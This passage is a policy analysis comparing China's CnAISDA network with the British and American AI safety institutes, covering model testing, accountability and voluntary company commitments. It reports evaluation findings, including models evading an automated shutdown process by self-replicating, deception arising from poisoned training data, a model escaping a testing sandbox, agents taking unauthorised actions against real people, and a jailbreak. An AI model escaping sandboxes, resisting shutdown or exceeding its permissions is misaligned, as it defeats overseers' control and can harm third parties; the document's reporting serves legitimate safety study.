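| Choose risks and tests | AISI | Each member |
| Run the tests | AISI's staff, sometimes with the American centre | Each member's staff |
| Check the results | AISI, sometimes with the American centre | Apparently the member that ran the tests |
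| Tell the developer | AISI | CAICT, for companies that register; unclear for other members |
| Publish | AISI, usually naming the model | Each member; CAICT withholds most names |
| Act | The developer, and ministers if they choose | The developer, and the CAC for public chatbots |

In Britain one organisation takes every step except the last. It has built up its access to models one company at a time. In November and December 2024 it published the results of pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which it had run with the American institute. It expanded its collaboration with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that covers high-risk capabilities and safeguards.

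A worrying test result does not oblige anyone to act in either country, although China's cyberspace regulator, which mostly checks content, can hold back a public chatbot. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the political scientist Jeff Ding's ChinAI newsletter, summarizes an interview with Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law. Zhang said that Chinese rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and quick reports to the government.

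The voluntary commitments that CAICT and other members reissued in July 2025 include safety testing. CAICT collected 43 common practices for carrying them out, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found the disclosures fairly generic and of little help in judging any one company. AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese companies that signed similar commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, though compliance was also uneven elsewhere.

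### Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk reports

Shanghai AI Laboratory has run the most detailed tests for catastrophic risk of any member. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI published a framework to help developers manage severe risks from general-purpose models. The framework covers identifying risks, setting thresholds, testing, mitigation and governance. Concordia AI calls it China's first comprehensive framework of this kind, but as a co-author it is not an independent source.

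The framework uses a yellow line as an early warning and a red line to mark outcomes that nobody should tolerate. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, where developers can release it normally and keep monitoring it. A model between the lines needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is under control. Testers place the lines by considering the setting in which someone would use the model, the source of the harm, and the abilities the harm would require. For a cyberattack, these might be a network of hijacked computers, a criminal group, and the ability to find and exploit weaknesses without help.

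The laboratory applied the framework the same month in Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which assesses 18 models and names them all. Eight were Chinese, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and ten were foreign, from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. No model crossed a red line in any of the areas that the laboratory rated:

| Risk area | Result, July 2025 |
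|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| AI research without human control | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Most models possibly yellow; the laboratory could not rule it out |
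| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

The biological and chemical result is the least reassuring, because the laboratory wrote that it would need more detailed study to reach a firmer conclusion. The laboratory also noticed that newly released models' safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion were gradually getting worse.

The methods are close to British and American ones. The laboratory ran most of its general tests on its own platform, OpenCompass. For tasks that require a model to take several steps with tools, it used Inspect, the British institute's open-source testing software. Because Inspect is public, a British tester could in principle repeat some of the 2025 tests with the same software and settings. AI Frontiers cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who saw the evaluations increasingly resembling British and American ones in both the choice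 of risks and the methods. In 2024 IAPS had already singled out the laboratory's SALAD-Bench, a set of questions about toxic content, weapons and manipulation, and FLAMES, which tests whether a model's values match those of people.

To compare risk with general ability, the laboratory gave each model a capability score. It first rescaled the results on each benchmark linearly, so that the lowest result among the models in the study became 0 and the highest became 1. The final score gives equal weight to a model's average on general benchmarks, such as mathematics and coding, and its average on benchmarks for the risk in question. This is a sensible way to rank a group of models, but each score depends on the other models in the group. Adding one much stronger model would lower the others' scores, and readers cannot compare scores between editions that cover different models.

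The laboratory's access was much weaker than its methods. It ran most open models itself on only eight Nvidia A100 processors, and used DeepSeek's models and the largest Llama model through commercial interfaces. It could test the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google only as an ordinary customer. If one of these models refused a dangerous request, the laboratory could not ask the developer to switch off the safeguards to see what the model could do. The results therefore measure the public versions of closed models fairly well, but their underlying abilities less well.

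### The 2026 edition

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) updated the assessment in February 2026. Version 1.5 has 21 authors and covers 13 models that were available by the end of January, again naming each one. Eight are Chinese, including Moonshot's Kimi K2, Zhipu's GLM-4.7 and Alibaba's Qwen3-max, and five are American, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It covers five of the seven risk areas, omitting collusion as well as biological and chemical weapons, the area where the first edition was most uncertain.

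The cyber tests illustrate how the laboratory works. Its benchmark, PACEbench, contains 32 challenges in four groups. In group A (17 challenges) the model attacks one machine with a known weakness. In B (7) it faces several machines and, in most cases, has to work out which are vulnerable. In C (5) it must break into one machine to reach the next, and in D (3) a modern firewall protects the target. The model gets five attempts at each challenge, and one success is enough. The overall score is a weighted sum:

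Score = 0.2*A* + 0.3*B* + 0.3*C* + 0.2*D*

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with a weighted total of 0.335 from scores of 0.59, 0.37, 0.133 and 0.333 on the four groups. GPT-5.2 followed with 0.280. The best Chinese model was Qwen3-max with 0.190, and Kimi K2 scored 0.063. No model completed the longest attack, which ran through two connected networks, and Liu and colleagues concluded that the threat from autonomous, high-level attacks was still low.

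The published account contains contradictions that an outside reviewer would probably have caught. According to the text, no model beat a firewall, but the results table shows one success in three for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1. If the text is right, Claude's total falls to about 0.27, though the ranking of the ten models in the table stays the same. The text also lists ByteDance's Seed-OSS as the weakest model, with 0.075, although Kimi K2 and Grok-4 scored lower. Several results in groups B and C, such as 0.05 and 0.067, are impossible under the stated rule that each challenge counts only as a success or a failure, so the laboratory probably gave partial credit. These contradictions do not overturn the main finding that the models were much better at exploiting single weaknesses than at long attacks.

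In the self-replication test, the laboratory gave a model the job of keeping an online service running while an automatic process kept shutting down copies of it. The model could escape this by starting a separate copy elsewhere in the system. Most models noticed the problem and added copies, but usually in the place where the process was removing them. Fourteen of the 21 configurations never made the escape, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed it in 70 percent of attempts in its ordinary mode. Liu and colleagues describe this as behaviour under a threat to survival, but the laboratory had told the model that it must keep the service available. The test is therefore better evidence of what models can do when given such a job than of any wish to survive. It also used the 2025 models, not the newer ones.

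The laboratory also tested remedies in the new edition. In one test, it trained a small Qwen model to resist manipulation, which reduced the average shift in the model's opinions by 62 percent without harming its general performance. Remedies for deception were less successful. Models became dishonest on unrelated subjects when only 1 to 5 percent of their training data consisted of bad examples, and cleaning the data helped only partly.

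The title pages of both editions credit only Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, co-wrote the second and is listed as an expert on CnAISDA's website, so he could have added the network's name if the members had wanted a joint product. Liu and colleagues caution that they may not have drawn out the models' full abilities, and that benchmark scores are only a stand-in for real harm.

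### CAICT's assessments

CAICT tests models more like a certification body, and its ties to industry give it a kind of access that the laboratory lacks. It launched a safety benchmark in April 2024 with the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, whose member companies supply models. According to IAPS, CAICT's Fangsheng platform checked outputs for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". It also apparently tested whether a model would appeal for rights of its own, which is closer to concerns about losing control of AI.

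In July 2025 CAICT published an assessment of 15 models that write computer code, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one "controllable", its safest category, three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk. According to ChinAI, CAICT made most of the results anonymous, so a programmer could learn that two models were rated high risk but could not be sure which ones. Withholding names probably makes companies more willing to take part and lets them repair faults quietly. It also removes the pressure of bad publicity, and companies face little other pressure without an inspector who can order repairs.

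CAICT's November 2025 research report on AI safety and security included more results of this kind. CAICT and Ant Group, the fintech company, tested DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6 percent of its chains of reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a new type of content risk. An unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful output three times as often when testers tried to provoke it. The report also described how researchers at Peking University, another CnAISDA member, found that some short prompts could make R1 reason without end. The findings cover *anquan* in the senses of both content control and technical reliability, and include little about weapons or loss of control.

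For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register their products, scheduled the tests for June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publish the results. The tests cover coding models, the platforms on which developers build models, AI smartphones, software agents that automate security work, and how independently AI can write code. The last comes closest to what the British institute studies, because a model that programs well by itself might also speed up AI research. Most of the others are ordinary product tests. Ding had earlier said that CAICT's evaluation clearly stood out among three Chinese ones for its regular updates.

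### Tsinghua, Peking and Beijing

At CnAISDA's closed-door dialogue in July 2026, Andrew Yao introduced his Tsinghua team's latest safety benchmarks and its work on automating frontier model evaluation. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University reports that he grouped the risks into misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", presumably the weakening of people's thinking as they rely on AI. His colleague Xu Wei also spoke on safety benchmarks. The institute's notice names no models and gives no scores.

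Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory presented the Safety Capability Maturity Model at the same event. Maturity models come from software engineering, where they usually grade an organisation's procedures on a scale from improvised to well controlled. A maturity model for AI safety would probably grade a developer's staff, rules and records for managing risk rather than the danger of its product. The notice does not describe the levels. Zhou Bowen had proposed a scale from L1 to L5 in 2025 that ties safety requirements to the abilities of AI systems, and the two ideas may be related.

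Some testing involves both members and non-members of the network. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for evaluating frontier risks from Beijing-AISI, which is not a member, and a laboratory at the Institute of Automation, which is. The last author, Zeng Yi, belongs to both institutions. CnAISDA is not among the five affiliations on the title page.

Concordia AI, which helped write the Shanghai framework, has since worked with Z.AI, a company that grew out of Tsinghua research and develops the GLM models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) has five authors from Concordia AI and three from Z.AI. It covers models that anyone can download, and it gives a Chinese company a direct part in writing the rules it might follow. Neither organisation belongs to CnAISDA, so the framework also shows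 that useful work on frontier risk in China can happen outside the network.

### Two models tested in Britain

UK AISI has tested frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its work on one American and one Chinese model in 2026 shows what a dedicated staff and privileged access can produce.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and UK AISI published its results that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on the hardest level of the institute's security puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a later comparison in which Mythos Preview scored 68.6 percent, just behind GPT-5.5 at 71.4 percent. The two Mythos Preview scores may differ because the institute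 changed some of the tasks or repeated the runs.

Single puzzles do not show whether a model can carry out a whole attack, so the institute had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. A model could use up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text it reads and writes, on each attempt, or a billion over ten attempts. The institute expected models to do even better with more tokens, and it later published research showing that the usual limits on computing can lead testers to underestimate a model's ability.

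| Model | Published | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | – | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |

Shah (2026) reports the May result in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* and adds that the newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before. The institute cautioned that its networks had no defenders who might respond to an attack, and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The first results therefore showed that Mythos Preview could attack small, badly protected companies after gaining entry to their networks, but left open whether it could attack well-defended ones. In the meantime, the institute advised organisations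 to take measures such as installing security updates and keeping better logs, and referred them to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by the 27th, which would let anyone download the model. The British institute and the American centre, then called CAISI, issued a joint assessment on 23 July, four days before that deadline, and CAISI updated it in August (CAISI, 2026). The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited the tests the two bodies could run.

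K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real weaknesses in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The previous best open model, GLM-5.2, had scored 24 percent. K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. In the simulated company, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For this comparison, the testers had switched off the safeguards of the American closed models, which the public cannot do.

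The two bodies also place models on a common scale, on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. K3's position is less certain than the others' because it rests on ExploitBench alone. AISI had separately estimated that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

CnAISDA's members have published nothing comparable to either result. The February edition of the Shanghai report covers Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the predecessors available when the laboratory stopped collecting models. CAICT's 2026 round was due to finish in July, the month Moonshot released K3. The British institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory both tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, but on different attacks with different limits. PACEbench allowed a model at most 150 steps, while the British budget allowed very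 long attempts. The laboratory's February finding that no model could complete a long attack was therefore partly a result of the limits it set. Two months later, a stronger model with a larger budget completed the British institute's long attack.

The reasons differ for the two models. Anthropic considered Mythos too powerful for general release, so a laboratory that depends on public interfaces could not have tested it. This is awkward for Beijing because the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos in September 2026 among the American models that could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Lack of access is not the reason for K3, a Chinese model with open weights. A member with enough hardware could have tested it and may have done so privately. K3 would have been an obvious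 choice for a first joint publication if the members wanted one.

Dangerous tests also require a secure environment. In August, K3 escaped from a sandbox that used the British institute's software during an evaluation by the American group Frontier Security, according to RANE's *China Moonshot AI Escapes Sandbox During Testing* (2026). The British institute also disclosed that agents in one of its own routine cyber tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* had stated as recently as December 2025 that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. In October 2026 the institute published an analysis of the incident and described new security measures. A single institute can at least investigate its own failure and change its procedures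 everywhere at once, whereas each member of a network would have to learn the lesson separately or hear of it from the others.

### The case for pooling the members' work

A network has some advantages for testing, since no single Chinese institution does all of the work. CAICT can get companies to register their products, Shanghai AI Laboratory has tests for catastrophic risks, Tsinghua is working on automated evaluation, and researchers at Peking University found a fault in one of the country's best-known models. A second team might also have noticed the contradictions in the Shanghai report before publication.

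So far the members seem to have made little use of these advantages. In July 2025 both CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. CAICT looked mainly at code and withheld most model names, while Shanghai AI Laboratory looked at catastrophic risks and named the models. If they had tested the same named versions and compared results, they would have produced a better-supported judgement than either could alone. Instead, an outsider cannot tell whether their results agree. CAICT's report did include the Peking University discovery, so findings do reach other members, but ordinary publication can achieve that too.

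The lack of a shared access agreement is probably the larger problem. Nothing public suggests that Shanghai AI Laboratory may test a model that a company has registered with CAICT. The laboratory has had to use DeepSeek's commercial interface, even though DeepSeek had signed the commitments that CAICT's alliance organised in December 2024. The British and American institutes are also separate organisations, but in April 2024 they signed an agreement to test models jointly and share research, access and staff, and they were still working together two years later, on K3. CnAISDA's eight members have no publicly known agreement of this kind.

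The members also have no obligation to act for one another. If Shanghai AI Laboratory put a Chinese model in the red zone, the developer should suspend work under the laboratory's framework, but the framework is only a guideline. If CAICT refused to certify a product, the company could still sell it. In Britain it is at least clear who must warn ministers, whereas in China each member might reasonably assume that another had passed on the warning.

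The network's members have not published any joint tests under a common name. Until they do, the network's testing capacity is at most the sum of its members' separate efforts, and less whenever two members duplicate work without comparing results.

### Whether China has a national testing body

The Third Plenum's 2024 decision left open who would oversee AI safety. A year later, the World AI Conference in Shanghai released the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which called for systems of risk testing and for shared platforms whose results different countries would recognise. Concordia AI noted at the time that the plan came from the conference rather than directly from the central government, and that nobody had publicly identified a government body to carry it out.

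By September 2026, Chinese standards allowed developers to commission safety assessments from third parties and envisaged that outside evaluation bodies and security researchers would test open models, according to a Reuters article carried by The Straits Times. Such a system has many testers, and developers may choose their own. It would suit CAICT, which already issues certificates, and could bring work to Shanghai AI Laboratory. The article named no national testing body, though it had good reason to mention one. That doesn't rule one out, because the article was about the risk of losing control of AI, and a ministry could have set up a testing unit without much publicity.

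Two details from 2026 suggest that the Chinese government had not yet settled the role of safety institutes. Participants in CnAISDA's July dialogue discussed that role, which they would hardly have done if it were already settled. Xue Lan's talk there on "national AI capability assessment" could have been about a national system for assessing models, but it was more probably about how advanced different countries are in AI. In August a senior foreign ministry official said that China was speeding up research on broader AI legislation. A law could name an official tester and give it a right of access to unreleased models. No member of CnAISDA is publicly known to have that right.

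## Who answers to whom

A CnAISDA member that found a dangerous model would have no published duty to warn anybody, and it is unclear who could complain if the member kept quiet. A body is accountable when an identifiable person or office can demand an explanation from it and act on a bad one. Four questions help to show how accountable a body is: who appoints its leaders, who funds it, who receives its reports, and who can change or close it. Most of the answers are missing for CnAISDA. All four are available for the British and American institutes, although this did not prevent the American centre's troubles in 2026.

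### Appointments and money

The British institute belongs to the Cabinet Office and the American centre to the Commerce Department, so the government of the day decides who runs them. Singer and colleagues note that the American institute's founding director resigned soon after Trump took office. Two more directors left in 2026. The Senate has to confirm the head of NIST, but not the centre's director.

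No source names a director of CnAISDA or describes how the members would choose one. The experts on its website hold posts elsewhere and answer to the superiors who appointed them. The industry ministry could replace the president of CAICT, for example, and so change who speaks for CAICT in the network, but it has no such power over a Tsinghua professor. Tsinghua has its own supervisors, and Singer and colleagues point out that Chinese university presidents are generally Communist Party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national ones. The party can therefore influence every member, but through a different ministry, academy or city government for each. None of these superiors has publicly taken responsibility for what the eight members do together.

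Parliament approves the British department's budget and Congress approves the Commerce Department's, so legislators can ask what the money achieved. AI Frontiers reported in October 2025 that CnAISDA had no budget of its own. Members presumably pay for its events, though no source confirms this. If the network has no budget, nobody can punish it by cutting one, but no funder has a reason to ask how its money was spent.

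### What "government support" means

In February 2025 Fu Ying wrote that the network was "established with government support". In July Huo Fupeng, who directs the NDRC's Center for Innovation-Driven Development, said that several institutions had set it up "with the support of the government". Both described the institutions as the founders and the government as their supporter. Neither named a department or said whether the support was money, permission or an instruction.

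Huo's statement carries more weight than Fu's because Huo held an official post, whereas Fu had left the foreign ministry. But Huo was speaking at the network's own session, and the head of a centre under the NDRC does not necessarily speak for the whole commission. Singer and colleagues had suggested the NDRC as a possible patron a month earlier, and Huo's appearance makes that somewhat more likely. It does not prove it, since Shanghai's executive vice mayor, Wu Wei, opened the same session, according to Concordia AI, and nobody has taken the city to be the network's patron.

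Other Chinese bodies have clearer origins than CnAISDA, such as the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which four agencies founded. Chinese associations that register with the authorities have generally needed a government unit to supervise them. If CnAISDA were registered, the paperwork would probably identify that unit. Because its legal form is undocumented, it is harder to tell who, if anyone, supervises it.

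### Reports and the power to close

The British institute reports to its minister, who answers to Parliament. Members of Parliament can question the minister, select committees can call officials to give evidence, and the National Audit Office audits the department's accounts. But no law establishes the institute, so ministers could close it as easily as they moved it to the Cabinet Office.

Congress can also hold hearings and controls the American centre's money. Senator Budd used a much milder method in June 2026, when he wrote to the White House about reports of an order to stop publishing evaluations. The centre had stopped publishing them by November, so his letter apparently achieved little, but he knew whom to write to and his question is on the record.

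A Chinese legislator with a similar worry about CnAISDA would have no obvious office to contact. Singer and colleagues list advising the government as one of the network's roles, but no source identifies a department that receives the advice, and CnAISDA is not known to publish an annual report. Nobody has published rules for closing it or changing its membership. In practice, Tsinghua could stop hosting it, and whoever oversees the other members could withdraw them. The party leadership could make either happen without announcing a decision.

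| Question | CnAISDA | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the leaders? | No published procedure and no named director | The government, through the Cabinet Office | The government, through the Commerce Department |
| Who pays? | No separate budget found in 2025; probably the members | The government, with money that Parliament votes | The government, with money that Congress votes |
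| Who receives reports? | No named office | The responsible minister, who answers to Parliament | NIST and the Commerce Department, which answer to Congress |
| Who can change or close it? | No published rule; in practice the members' superiors and the party leadership | Ministers, without a new law | The administration, without a new law; Congress, by law or through the budget |

### The companies' promises

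CnAISDA's only known demands of companies are in the voluntary safety commitments, and it did not write the original version. Seventeen firms signed that version in December 2024, and Concordia AI reports that five more had joined by July 2025. The English text of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists some signatories under unfamiliar legal names, such as "Beijing DeepQuest AI" for DeepSeek and "Shanghai Xiyu" for MiniMax.

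| Kind of company | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Large technology groups | Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance (through its cloud business, Volcano Engine), Huawei, Tencent |
| Developers of general-purpose models | DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu, 01.AI |
| Older AI specialists | Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime |
| State-owned telecoms companies | China Mobile, China Telecom's AI company |
| Cybersecurity | 360 |
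| Joined by July 2025 | Honor and Vivo (phones), Qi An-Xin and Sangfor (cybersecurity), ZTE (telecoms equipment) |

The list covers much of the industry but omits Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 was the Chinese model that British and American testers chose for a joint assessment in July 2026. The five newcomers mostly sell devices, networks and security products, so they add few developers of frontier models.

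Scott Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) a month after the signing, saw strong similarities between the Chinese commitments and those companies had made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Three companies have made both sets of commitments. Zhipu signed in Seoul, and 01.AI and MiniMax added their names in Paris the following February. The Chinese commitments are weaker in one important respect. The Seoul signatories promised to set risk thresholds and, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported, not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. The Chinese signatories promised to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but each company chooses its own, and the commitments don't require it to stop when a model crosses one.

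The Chinese signatories also promised that specialists would test models before every release or update, using red-teaming and other methods. For large models, the testers were to give priority to general abilities such as reasoning, and to performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Weapons and cyberattacks are not on that list. Singer recalled that an earlier DeepSeek model had reportedly given a user a recipe for methamphetamine after someone got round its safeguards. A company could follow the list and still miss a fault like that.

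### The version of July 2025

CAICT led the revision and released it at CnAISDA's session in Shanghai with representatives of Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID. Most of the text is the same:

| Subject | December 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the promises | Companies | "Members" of CnAISDA, with CAICT in the lead |
| Safety teams, model testing, data, infrastructure, transparency | Commitments 1 to 5 | The same five, with small changes to the English wording |
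| Frontier risks | Assess bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots | Assess and prevent misuse in frontier fields and high-risk settings |
| International cooperation | No separate commitment | New commitment 7, which also covers public education and skills |
| Duty to withhold a dangerous model | None | None |
| Named inspector or penalty | None | None |

Concordia AI thought that the revision put slightly more weight on frontier safety but did not define the risks. The revised sixth commitment adds misuse in high-risk settings, which could include the weapons that CAICT's president warned about at the session. But it drops the reference to uncontrollable elements in agents, the only phrase in the original commitments that came close to addressing loss of control of AI. This is surprising because Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who are both known for warning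 about that danger, were speaking at the event.

The change in who made the promises is also odd. The companies had promised to regulate themselves, but in July the network's members, none of which is a company, made the promises "through industry self-regulation". BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory develop models, so the promises could apply to their own work, but CAICT and CCID have no comparable models to test before release. The members may have meant only to sponsor the promises, but then the text should have identified who was making them.

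The release text also did not list any companies, which makes DeepSeek's widely noticed absence from the second round hard to interpret. AI Frontiers reported that the company was "conspicuously absent", but Concordia AI described the five newcomers as joining the original 17, which included DeepSeek. CAICT's January 2026 report on AI safety governance also counts 22 signatories of the December 2024 commitments. DeepSeek may have stayed away from the event or declined to endorse the new wording, but it does not seem to have withdrawn from the old commitments, so its absence is weak evidence that it refused to be bound.

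### Who checks compliance

In both versions the signatories accept the "oversight of all stakeholders", without naming a specific overseer. CAICT comes closest to an inspector. It runs the website where companies describe what they have done, and in July 2025 it promised to follow up through disclosure and testing. According to its January 2026 report, 18 companies disclosed their practices that month under the original six commitments, so at least four of the 22 signatories disclosed nothing in that round. The 43 practices on the website were the companies' own accounts, and Concordia AI found them generic.

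It is doubtful that anyone outside a company could discover a broken promise. Suppose a signatory updated its chatbot without the red-teaming it had promised. CAICT might find out if the company had registered the product for one of its assessments, but registration is voluntary, and CAICT has withheld most names from its published results. The cyberspace regulator could examine the chatbot under its own binding rules, which do not depend on these promises. Outside researchers could show that the model was unsafe, but not that the company had skipped a test. Proving that would probably take a whistleblower, and the commitments do not protect whistleblowers.

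In its January 2026 report, CAICT admits that the industry has no authoritative common system of safety tests, that different organisations' results are hard to compare, and that companies vary in their ability to test themselves. It adds that large corporate groups usually place AI safety in one business department, which struggles to coordinate the rest. A company could therefore appoint the safety team that the first commitment requires and still give it little influence. CAICT would need both common tests and well-placed safety teams to judge compliance fairly.

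The promises have multiplied since then, with little sign of stricter checking. At the industry alliance's yearly plenary meeting in February 2026, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, named stronger industry self-discipline as one of the alliance's five aims for the year, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). The alliance also released version 2.0 of its safety benchmark, and Yu wanted the alliance to establish a national platform for testing and validation. SESEC's account does not mention the safety commitments. A national platform could eventually provide the common tests that CAICT found lacking, but Yu presented it as a way to encourage innovation, and it may have little to do with checking promises.

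On 4 November 2026, CAICT issued another pledge with companies including Huawei, Tencent, Ant Group, Alibaba and Douyin, ByteDance's video business. Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) reports that 20 organisations launched this "self-discipline convention" for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The signatories promised risk assessments, monitoring and a mechanism to cut off an agent that behaves abnormally, and promised that users would keep final control over important matters.

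The convention is more specific than the July 2025 text and again covers agents getting out of control, a topic the drafters had removed. But it too relies on self-discipline, and CAICT presented it at the World Internet Conference with companies as its partners. CnAISDA sponsored the safety commitments in 2025 but does not seem to have become the usual sponsor of such promises.

AI Frontiers proposed compliance as a key indicator of how seriously Chinese developers take safety. The test is sensible, but outsiders can't apply it properly because the published material shows only which companies signed and, in general terms, what most of them claim to have done.

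### Members with interests of their own

CAICT, which would have to do the checking, has close ties to the companies. It provides the secretariat of the alliance they belong to, collects their disclosures and certifies their products. In its January 2026 report, CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, all signatories, for their guidance and support. According to SESEC, a former vice minister of industry chairs the alliance's strategic committee and a China Mobile executive is a vice-chair. Wei Kai, listed as an expert on CnAISDA's website, presented the alliance's annual report.

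These ties probably help CAICT get products to test and frank accounts of how companies work. They also mean that CAICT needs the cooperation of companies it might have to accuse. Its parent ministry is unlikely to push it to confront them, since the ministry's main task is to help industry grow. At the February plenary, Gan Xiaobin, a senior ministry official, gave the alliance four priorities. The first three were chips and models, wider use of AI, and international collaboration, and only the fourth covered security tools and self-regulation.

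Shanghai AI Laboratory has a different conflict of interest, because it both builds and tests models. In July 2025 it presented SafeWork-R1, a model it had trained to reason about safety, in the same week as its assessment of 18 models from outside developers. The laboratory thus avoided assessing its own models, but readers could not see how they would have scored. Huo Fupeng had also cited the laboratory's "45-degree law", the idea that safety should improve in step with ability, as a leading Chinese example. A laboratory that the state presents as an example of safe development might hesitate to publish an alarming result about its own systems.

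At Tsinghua the interests are more personal, because professors may be asked to judge companies that their former students founded or joined. Andrew Yao's institute runs the Yao Class, an undergraduate programme that Singer and colleagues call a feeder for some of China's leading AI start-ups. Zhipu, a signatory, grew out of Tsinghua research. Such ties are common wherever AI research is concentrated in a few universities, and many good evaluators have them. A body that tests models would normally ask its staff to declare them, but no source describes such a rule at CnAISDA.

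None of this shows that a member has changed a finding to protect anyone. Shanghai AI Laboratory has named Chinese models with poor results, which counts in its favour. In principle, a network can also have a member with no stake in a model test it in place of one that has a stake, which a single institute cannot do. CnAISDA's members would need to agree on who should step aside and when, but they could do so without new staff or money.

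### What single institutes depend on

The British and American institutes do not sell models, but they need developers' goodwill to get access to unreleased ones, which gives evaluators a reason to word their reports cautiously. An outside reader cannot easily tell whether a mild report means that the model is safe or that the evaluators wanted to keep their access.

Single institutes also depend on ministers, who usually want AI companies to invest and grow. In October 2026, Britain promised its institute more money as part of a larger package of AI measures. The American centre is supposed to examine risks, promote American AI and publish evaluations of Chinese competitors. An unfavourable report on a Chinese model serves all three purposes, so foreign readers have some reason to be suspicious of it. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 was easier to trust because the British institute took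 part.

Political control over funding can also cause unintended damage. The United States had committed $11 million to the international network of safety institutes, including $3.8 million through the Agency for International Development. Singer and colleagues warned in June 2025 that the network might face a funding gap because the Trump administration had largely dismantled that agency. CnAISDA's members are less exposed to a single decision like this because each has its own source of funding.

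Conflicts of interest are easier to challenge at the single institutes. NIST publishes the mandate of its AI centre, so anyone can point out that promoting an industry conflicts with assessing its risks. With CnAISDA, a critic would first have to find out whether a statement came from the network, CAICT or the companies' alliance, and then which interests influenced it.

### Whether the ambiguity is useful

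Singer and colleagues describe CnAISDA's status as deliberately ambiguous and see advantages in it. Experts gain a more prominent platform abroad while keeping their positions at home, and the party can decide later what the network should do. The arrangement may also let scholars speak more openly than officials could. Yao told the World AI Conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He, Xue Lan and Fu claimed in the International Dialogues statement of July 2025 that some systems already showed a tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. If these scholars were government spokesmen, foreign governments would treat such words as Chinese policy, and Beijing would probably want to approve them first.

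The state also benefits, because it can let the scholars test an idea with foreigners, such as red lines, then adopt it if the response is good and otherwise treat it as the opinion of a few professors. Many governments use unofficial dialogues this way, and the practice is valuable on a subject as sensitive as advanced AI.

The weakness of this argument is that the scholars could already speak openly. Yao made his remark seven months before the network was launched, and the International Dialogues have been meeting since 2023. CnAISDA added the claim to be China's counterpart to the safety institutes, which matters to foreigners only if someone in government backs it. Huo's statement made the claim more credible but reduced the distance the state is supposed to gain.

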